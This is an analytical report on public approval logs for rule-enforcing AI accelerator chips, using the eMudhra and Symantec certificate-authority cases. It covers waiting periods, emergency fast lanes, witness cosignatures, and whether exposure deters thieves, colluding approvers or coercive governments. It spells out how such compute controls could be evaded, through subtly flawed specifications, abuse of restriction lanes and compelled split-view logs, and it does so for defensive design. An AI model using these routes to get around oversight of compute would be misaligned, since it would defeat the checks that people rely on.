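The compromise of eMudhra's keys led Apple to block eight of the company's issuing certificates in October 2026. No one had to steal the keys, because they were small enough to guess. A private key of this kind should be a random number more than 100 digits long. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reports that on 30 April 2025 a faulty script produced eight keys smaller than 256, including the number 4. Six were for issuing website certificates and two for signing software.

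Anyone could recover such a key from the public certificate. In the toy numbers used earlier for CoSi, a public key is 2 raised to the power of the private key, so someone who saw the public key 16 could try 1, 2, 3 and 4 and find that the private key is 4. Recovering an eMudhra key took at most 256 attempts, which a laptop can make in under a second. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates*, published on 22 October, almost certainly describes the same incident, since the number of keys, the date and the danger all match. "Leaked" is misleading, because anyone with the certificates could work out the keys from the start.

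More than 17 months passed before a researcher known as Wayne found the weakness on 17 October 2026, while checking a public database of authorities' certificates. The response was much quicker. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) puts Wayne's report at 18:05 UTC that day. Mozilla received a report at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th.

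An attacker who wanted to deceive users of the main browsers would have had to log the forged certificate, where others could see it. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reported on 21 October that there was no evidence of misuse so far. But a forgery aimed at software that does not require logging need not appear in the logs, so finding none there is only weak evidence that no such attack took place.

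Older devices stayed exposed because many programs rely on a stored set of trusted authorities that only a software update can change. Firefox and Chrome regularly download a short list of blocked certificates without needing a new version of the browser, but many other programs do not use such lists. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026) reports that on 20 October, fixes were ready for Ubuntu and the Go language but still pending for Node.js, a widely used tool for running web software. A router whose maker has stopped issuing updates will never receive a fix. On 30 October, Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) was still tracking how much of the internet remained exposed.

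Mozilla suggested that operators who could not block the eight certificates individually consider removing the root certificates above them. Removing the roots would also cut off honest sites. eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing, and on 22 October it announced it was leaving the global web-certificate business (Greig 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*).

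Monitors of an approval log could quickly test every new key for this kind of weakness as soon as it appeared, but only if someone thought to run the test.

### The condition for stopping an abuse

If chips accept approvals immediately, some harm happens before even a fast response. A *waiting period* is a fixed time for which an approval must be public before devices accept it. A 14-day wait would have been long enough to stop the Google certificates in the table, but only six of Fina's twelve. The web cannot use such a wait, because a new site needs a certificate within minutes and some certificates will last only seven days. The example fleet could wait much more easily, because it gets only about one new approval a week.

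A logged abuse is stopped only if

reading + recognition + response < waiting period

The waiting period starts when the approval becomes public, so the sum does not include time for publication. The witnesses should therefore also be mirrors, holding the record and the files its hashes refer to before they cosign. Otherwise the operator could log a hash, withhold the specification for 13 days, and leave monitors one day to read it.

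"Response" here means logging a cancellation. The fleet's rules might let any two of its five approvers cancel an approval during the wait, so that three colluding approvers could not complete an approval that the other two opposed. Two obstructive approvers could then block every change, but renewals could be exempt. A renewal that changes only the dates of the latest record needs no wait, since everything else in it is already public.

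### How a chip can count 14 days

An owner could end the wait early by setting a chip's clock forward. The chip can avoid relying on its clock by comparing two checkpoints:

1. Take the first checkpoint that covers the approval, and note the middle one of its five cosignature times.
2. Take a later checkpoint and do the same. Refuse the approval unless the second time is at least 14 days after the first.
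3. Add every record logged between the two checkpoints to the tree, and check that the root matches the later one.
4. Refuse the approval if any of those records cancels it.

Two dishonest witnesses cannot shift the middle time enough to end the wait early. At the fleet's usual pace, the owner must deliver about two extra records and a second checkpoint, roughly 5 kilobytes in all.

The third step solves the problem that left older devices exposed to eMudhra's keys. An owner cannot withhold a cancellation from a chip, so a cancellation logged during the waiting period stops the approval on every chip, including those with no network connection.

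### A stolen key and a harmful specification

Suppose a thief with three approvers' keys logs an approval for 2,000 accelerators. The approvers compare the log with their own lists once a week, so they may not see the record for seven days. They then need a day to confirm that none of them signed it, and two more to log a cancellation.

Now suppose three approvers really did sign, but the specification contains a subtle flaw. Reviewers might take 45 days to find it. That is somewhat longer than the five weeks it took to discover the xz backdoor, and much less than the year or so it took experts to question Dual_EC_DRBG. Persuading two approvers to act might take another ten days.

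| | Stolen keys | Harmful specification |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 7 days | 7 days |
| Recognition | 1 day | 45 days |
| Response | 2 days | 10 days |
| **Total** | **10 days** | **62 days** |
| Does a 14-day wait stop it? | Yes, with four days to spare | No |

The thief chooses when to act, so the approvers have to meet the deadline even in their slowest week of the year. If holidays stretched the reading interval to 12 days, the total would be 15 days and the theft would succeed. Reading the log every day would cut the normal total to four days, and would take little work because there are so few records.

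With the harmful specification, the 2,000 accelerators start using it on day 14. If they stop as soon as the approvers revoke it on day 62, they will have run for 2.3 million accelerator-hours under the flawed rule. The revocation could take up to 37 more days to reach isolated chips, which would raise the total to 4.1 million. That is only 6% less than the 4.3 million for a full 90-day approval. It is therefore far better to find the flaw a day before the wait ends than a day after.

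A longer wait gives reviewers more time. This table assumes that they have the same chance of finding the flaw on each day of reading, and that the last three days of the wait go on the response:

| Waiting period | Chance of stopping it, if 5% a day | Chance of stopping it, if 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 19% | 4% |
| 14 days | 43% | 10% |
| 30 days | 75% | 24% |
| 60 days | 95% | 44% |

Hiring better reviewers can achieve as much as waiting longer. If the daily chance of spotting a flaw rises from 1% to 5%, a 14-day wait becomes about as effective as a 60-day wait at 1%, without delaying honest changes more. No waiting period will help if nobody can recognise the flaw.

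### Waiting before installing software packages

Some tools that install software packages already offer a waiting period. In September 2025, pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, gained a setting to ignore versions younger than an age the user chooses. Two months later, the security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten recent attacks in which someone had put malicious code into a package or a similar tool. In eight, the malicious version was available for less than a week before someone discovered it. A 14-day wait would have protected users from every attack except the xz backdoor.

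This is encouraging evidence for waiting periods, but it comes only from attacks that people eventually found, most of them crude. Stealing a developer's password and adding code that steals more passwords resembles the stolen-key case. The xz backdoor, which took years to prepare, is closer to a carefully written harmful specification.

If everybody waits, there may be nobody left to notice a problem. Woodruff answers that security companies scan new packages as soon as they appear, so problems can be found before ordinary users are harmed. This would work for approvals too, if the fleet had paid reviewers. But slow logins on a running machine gave away the xz backdoor, and reviewers might have missed it by reading alone. During the wait, the fleet could also run each pending approval on a few isolated test chips, to look for odd behaviour as well as odd text.

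### Urgent repairs

A waiting period also delays good changes. If the checker has a serious flaw, a 14-day wait leaves all 100,000 accelerators vulnerable for another 33.6 million accelerator-hours. Publishing the repair also gives attackers those two weeks to exploit the flaw.

Designers will therefore want a fast lane for emergencies, and attackers will want to use it. The rule for entering the lane matters more than the length of the ordinary wait:

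| Who or what can skip the wait | Could a thief with three keys use it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any change that three approvers call urgent | Yes, for anything | The thief can call anything urgent |
| Any change that all five approvers sign | No | One missing or stubborn approver can block a repair |
| Any change that three approvers and three inspectors sign | No | Inspectors may be slow, or open to pressure |
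| Any change that provably makes the rules stricter | Yes, but not to loosen a rule | The thief can disable chips |

The first rule makes the waiting period pointless. The second rule keeps out thieves and stops approvers from colluding unless all five take part, but it gives each approver a veto when speed matters most.

The last rule looks attractive because it depends on mathematics instead of anyone's judgment. The approvers would supply a proof that the new rule implies the old one, and a proof-gated chip could verify it with the checker it already has. A thief could not use this lane to run a forbidden job. But these changes would also qualify:

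```
old rule     operations ≤ 10²⁶
change A     operations ≤ 10²⁶  and  memory ≠ 96 gigabytes
change B     false
```

Change A shuts down every 96-gigabyte chip, which could again single out one country. Change B forbids every job on every chip, and it qualifies because it permits nothing new.

Undoing the damage would be slow, because restoring the old rule counts as loosening. If the restoration had to wait the ordinary 14 days, the fleet would lose 33.6 million accelerator-hours to change B, worth about $67 million at $2 an hour.

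### Limits on the fast lane

Temporary restrictions would reduce this danger. The chip would keep its current record and apply the stricter rule on top of it. When the restriction expired, the chip would go back to the current record alone, which has already been through its wait. The fleet's limits might be:

- With three signatures, a restriction lasts three days, and approvers can use this power once every 30 days.
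- With four signatures, it lasts until a permanent version has finished its 14-day wait.

A thief with three keys could then halt the whole fleet for three days, losing 7.2 million accelerator-hours worth about $14 million. The approvers would have the rest of the month to replace the stolen keys. Without the monthly limit, the thief could sign a new restriction every three days and keep the chips switched off. Even three days might be enough for a state that wanted a rival's chips idle during a crisis.

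The chips could also reject any restriction that blocked any job on a published list of ordinary jobs. This would stop change B, but a careful attacker could write a rule that allowed only the jobs on the list.

Browsers already have a quick way to remove trust that cannot be used to add it. The lists that blocked eMudhra's certificates cannot make Firefox or Chrome accept a new authority, so someone who took over the lists could block access to websites but could not use them to impersonate a site. This is a sensible compromise for browsers, whose makers can correct a mistaken block within hours. An isolated chip might wait much longer for a correction, so its restrictions need to expire on their own.

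Repairs to the checker can use the same lane if chips run the old and new checkers together. Firmware repairs are harder, because there may be no practical way to prove that new firmware is stricter than the old. The approvers would probably want to seal such a repair so that attackers could not study it, which would also stop outside reviewers from reading it.

A short wait would still be useful for a sealed repair, because an approver can recognise a stolen signature without reading what it covers. The approvers in the earlier example need four days to stop a theft even if they read the log daily, so they would have to respond faster for a three-day wait to work. With staff on call, they might see the record within a day, confirm the theft in half a day and cancel it in one more. That adds up to two and a half days, so a three-day wait would stop the thief, and three inspectors could attest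 to the repair's contents. The fleet would remain vulnerable to the original flaw for 7.2 million accelerator-hours instead of 33.6 million.

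## Whether publicity deters a coerced or colluding authority

A waiting period stops an abuse only if somebody recognises it in time. A log might also deter abuses that nobody would have caught in time, if the people considering them expect to be exposed and have something to lose. How well this works depends on who those people are and what happens to them once they are exposed.

### The case for deterrence

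Syta and colleagues, who designed the CoSi protocol for combining cosignatures, argue that requiring cosignatures makes a stolen signing key much less useful to anyone who needs to act in secret, even if the witnesses barely check what they sign. A spy agency that has stolen an ordinary signing key can use it against chosen targets anywhere without the owner's knowledge. If devices also require cosignatures, the agency must either control enough witnesses too or show its false statement to an honest one.

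Agreeing in advance to public logging has been compared to a Ulysses pact, named after the hero whose crew tied him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. An approver who agrees to logging while free from pressure can later truthfully tell an official that it can sign but cannot keep the signature secret. An official who needs secrecy then has less reason to ask for the signature. But the approver can still sign, so the pact protects only against demands that depend on secrecy.

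In *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, Bryan Ford (2016) applied the idea to the FBI's demand for special iPhone software in the San Bernardino case. That demand was public, but the US government had earlier secretly demanded the master keys of Lavabit, an encrypted email service that Edward Snowden used. Even if Apple stored its key in hardware that prevented anyone from copying it, the government could order Apple to sign the software and say nothing.

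If iPhones required cosignatures, Apple would have to show the special version to witnesses in several countries. The witnesses might not know what it did, but they would see two different programs labelled 11.2.1, or one with an odd label such as "11.2.1fbi" that hardly any customers had received. Security researchers would then know which file to take apart. Sigsum's design also relies on the risk of exposure to deter attackers who would go ahead only if they expected nobody to notice.

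Ford adds that Apple would benefit too, because foreign customers and governments worry that the United States could secretly coerce the company. Approvers of AI chips would probably face the same suspicion from rival states, which would give honest approvers a reason to want the log.

### When exposure costs more than the abuse gains

A simple test is that publicity deters an abuse if

gain < chance of exposure × loss that follows

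Exposure here means that somebody recognises the abuse and can show who was responsible. A log entry alone is not enough.

Take a harmful specification that gives 2,000 of the example fleet's accelerators 90 days of forbidden computing, worth about $8.6 million. Suppose reviewers have a 1% chance of spotting the flaw on any given day. The formula used earlier for audits, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, then gives the chance that they find it within *n* days:

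| Days since logging | Chance of exposure | Expected loss, if exposure costs $20 million | Expected loss, if exposure costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13% | $2.6 million | $0 |
| 90 | 60% | $12 million | $0 |
| 365 | 97% | $19 million | $0 |

With a $20 million penalty, the expected loss exceeds the gain before the approval expires. The expected loss keeps growing afterwards because the record stays in the log, which should matter to an organisation that expects to keep operating. Exposure has no deterrent effect if no loss follows, even when it is certain to happen on the first day.

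A fixed penalty can also fail to deter larger abuses. Suppose the abuser obtains ten such approvals at once, each with a different flaw, for ten sites. The gain rises to $86 million, and the chance that reviewers find at least one flaw within 90 days is over 99.9%. If the penalty is still $20 million, the larger abuse is profitable even though a single approval would not be. Penalties therefore need to grow with the number of chips affected.

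The test also assumes that whoever decides on the abuse bears the loss. If a government compels three approvers to sign, it gets the computing while they are blamed. Threatening to ruin the approvers may make them resist harder, but the government loses nothing if they are ruined.

### How Symantec lost its certificate business

The case of Symantec, once one of the world's largest certificate authorities, is the best evidence that exposure can lead to a serious loss. In 2015, after Google questioned a certificate for google.com, Symantec admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then found several more using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for other people's domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever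 registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016.

On 19 January 2017, Andrew Ayer published an analysis that drew attention to more suspect certificates, according to *Issue T*, Symantec's reply to Mozilla. An investigation followed, and Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists 127 confirmed errors by CrossCert, a Korean company that could issue certificates in Symantec's name. CrossCert's staff had overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. CrossCert had also narrowed its audit to save money, which Symantec did not notice until 2017. Logs could not have revealed the unreviewed overrides or the narrowed audit, but the certificates in them gave browser makers specific questions to ask.

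The browser makers then agreed to stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a schedule that began with certificates issued before June 2016 and ended with nearly all the rest around October 2018. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the earlier certificates as the most at risk. These also predated compulsory logging, so outsiders had less chance to inspect them. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

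This shows that publicity can lead to punishment. It is weaker evidence that the prospect of punishment prevents abuse, because Symantec's problems continued after its first exposure. Symantec issued six more improper test certificates in March 2016, and CrossCert's errors continued into January 2017. Most of these failures look like carelessness rather than decisions made by weighing gains against losses. Any deterrent effect would have been on other authorities, where it is hard to observe.

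Browsers have since made withdrawing trust fairly routine. Zeltser (2026) writes in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* that the industry handled the 2024 loss of trust in Entrust, another large authority, without a crisis. After eMudhra's guessable keys came to light in 2026, Chrome removed one of the company's two roots. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced action against the other because the company had not convincingly answered questions about how it handled keys. Chrome will decide which certificates to reject based on the date of each one's earliest signed promise from a log. Logs can therefore help browsers carry out a punishment as well as justify it.

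The loss from a withdrawal of trust varies between companies, however. DigiNotar went bankrupt, but Greig reports that web certificates brought in only 1% of eMudhra's revenue. A company with so little at stake has less reason to be careful.

### An authority with no substitute

Google could punish Symantec because websites could replace their Symantec certificates with ones from any other authority that Chrome trusted. When Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock in 2025, Google noted that certificates from other authorities were unaffected.

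The example fleet has no such alternative. Removing three colluding approvers would leave two, one short of the threshold, so the fleet would stop once its current approvals expired. At $2 an hour per chip, owners could lose up to $4.8 million a day, so two days without computing could cost innocent owners more than the whole abuse was worth. Knowing this, the approvers might reasonably doubt that anyone would remove them. No approval log for AI chips exists, so this is an inference from how the web's penalties work.

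Rival authorities would make the threat of removing one more believable, but both ways of arranging them have drawbacks. If chips accepted approvals from either of two authorities, an abuser could choose the weaker one. The web has this problem, because almost any of its hundreds of authorities can issue a certificate for any site. If chips required approval from both, removing one would stop the fleet again.

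A standby authority might avoid both problems. Its keys would be on the chips from the start but would work only after five of the seven witnesses and three of the five inspectors had signed a statement dismissing the current approvers. The witnesses and inspectors would then be worth bribing, and the witnesses would have to judge misconduct, which they do not normally do.

A state can use a veto to block abusive changes, but vetoes are a crude punishment, because refusing to sign the next approval may shut down the state's own chips along with the offender's. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a state that had found a way around the rules on its own chips could use its veto to disable everyone else's.

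**Treaty penalties** can reach governments, which do not depend on selling certificates. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model, two rival states have an agreement, and if one breaks it, the other abandons it too and they race to build powerful AI. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1, and count both losing the race and a catastrophe as 0. Cheating pays if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheater's chance of winning > 1

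The chance of winning assumes that no catastrophe occurs. The result depends heavily on how much the states want to win:

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Cheating pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

A log helps by shortening the cheater's head start. The sooner a rival notices the cheating, the closer the cheater's chance of winning stays to 50%, which is below all three limits. The model probably overstates how stable agreements are, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat to catastrophe, a preference that makes racing more tempting.

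They also think rivals could respond faster if the agreement relied only on verification. When chips enforce the rules, a cheater may have escaped them while everyone else's chips still enforce them. In the example fleet, a wronged state would need three signatures and a 14-day wait to loosen the rules on its own chips. Publicity might therefore deter states less with proof-gated hardware than under an agreement that relied on inspections.

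### Who would be deterred

A thief with three approvers' keys should be the easiest to deter. Even if nobody identifies the thief, exposure makes the keys worthless, and stealing from three institutions is a lot of work for an approval that may never take effect. The main exceptions are a thief who only wants to cause disruption and one who expects nobody to read the log.

**A secretly compelled signer** has little choice, so the log has to deter the government that issued the order. If the government needs an unusual approval for one data centre, having to publish that approval may be enough to make the government look for another method. It might instead demand a change that looks like routine maintenance and order the signer to defend it. Reviewers might blame the signer without learning about the order. An order not to sign may leave no entry unless the log also records requests.

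A government that hides a flaw in a public specification also risks others finding and using it. Ford cites Juniper's network routers, which contained a copy of the suspected Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor. An unknown attacker took over the backdoor by changing its key. Similarly, if a government forced a loophole into the fleet's rules, a rival's chips could use it too, unless the rule also limited who could benefit. That limit would make the change look more suspicious.

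A state that does not mind being seen may even want publicity. In 2016, Apple reportedly asked for the FBI's order to be sealed, and the FBI wanted it public. Ford suspects that the FBI cared less about the phone than about winning a court precedent. When publicity is part of the gain, a higher chance of exposure makes the demand more attractive. A government that openly used three approvers to free its own chips from a rule might also want to show its strength. Only its rivals' response could deter it, and they would get little more from the log than a reliable date and a list of signatures.

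**An actor who needs to succeed only once** can ignore penalties that arrive too late. Someone might use forbidden computing to train a model, copy it elsewhere and no longer need the chips. A state might gamble on gaining such a large lead that nobody could punish it afterwards. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought this was not particularly plausible, because nearly instant verification might leave the state only hours.

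Detection through the fleet's log would be slower. In the earlier example, reviewers and approvers took 62 days to find and revoke a subtly harmful specification, and chips could use it for 48 of those days. Against this kind of actor, a longer wait and a limit on how many chips one approval can cover would probably help more than any later penalty.

### Secrecy orders that reach the log and its witnesses

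A government that can compel the approvers may also be able to compel the people who are supposed to expose them. Ford describes how this could defeat ordinary Certificate Transparency, or a version of it for software. The FBI could secretly force Apple to sign a special update, force two logs to sign false promises, and keep the target phone offline so that it could not report the update. Only those three organisations, all American, would have to cooperate.

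Treitz and Künnemann found that plain Certificate Transparency depends on honest logs. They also leave punishment outside the protocol, so someone with the power to punish must still act on a correct accusation.

For the example fleet, it matters whether an order demands silence or a false signature. An order that forbids the log's operator and a few witnesses to discuss an approval does not hide it, because anyone abroad can still read the entry. To hide it, the government must make the operator sign a second history and make enough witnesses cosign it. If the fleet's other safeguards work, the result depends on how many of these organisations it can compel:

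| Whom the government can compel | Can it hide the approval? |
|---|---|
| Three approvers | No, chips reject it unless it is in the log |
| Three approvers and the log's operator | No, honest witnesses will not sign two histories |
| The same, plus two witnesses | No, a split view needs three dishonest witnesses |
| The same, plus three witnesses | Yes |

The operator might obey a weaker order to publish the approval's hash but withhold the text. If the witnesses are also mirrors and no country has more than two, any five cosignatures include at least three from witnesses abroad, who would have complete copies and could publish them. Some reviewers should also work abroad, where a domestic order cannot silence them.

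Courts might refuse to order a false signature. Ford suggests that forcing Apple to create a new tool for the government may violate the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. A witness might argue similarly against having to sign a false history. But other countries have different laws, and a witness under a secrecy order might be unable to tell anyone it had lost. The fleet's designers should therefore assume that a government can obtain any signature within its reach.

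Allied governments could work together to coerce witnesses, so the limit of two witnesses per country should also apply to any group of states likely to cooperate.

A similar limit on approvers would give even stronger protection. If no such group could compel more than two of the five approvers, none could force an approval, even if it did not mind being seen.
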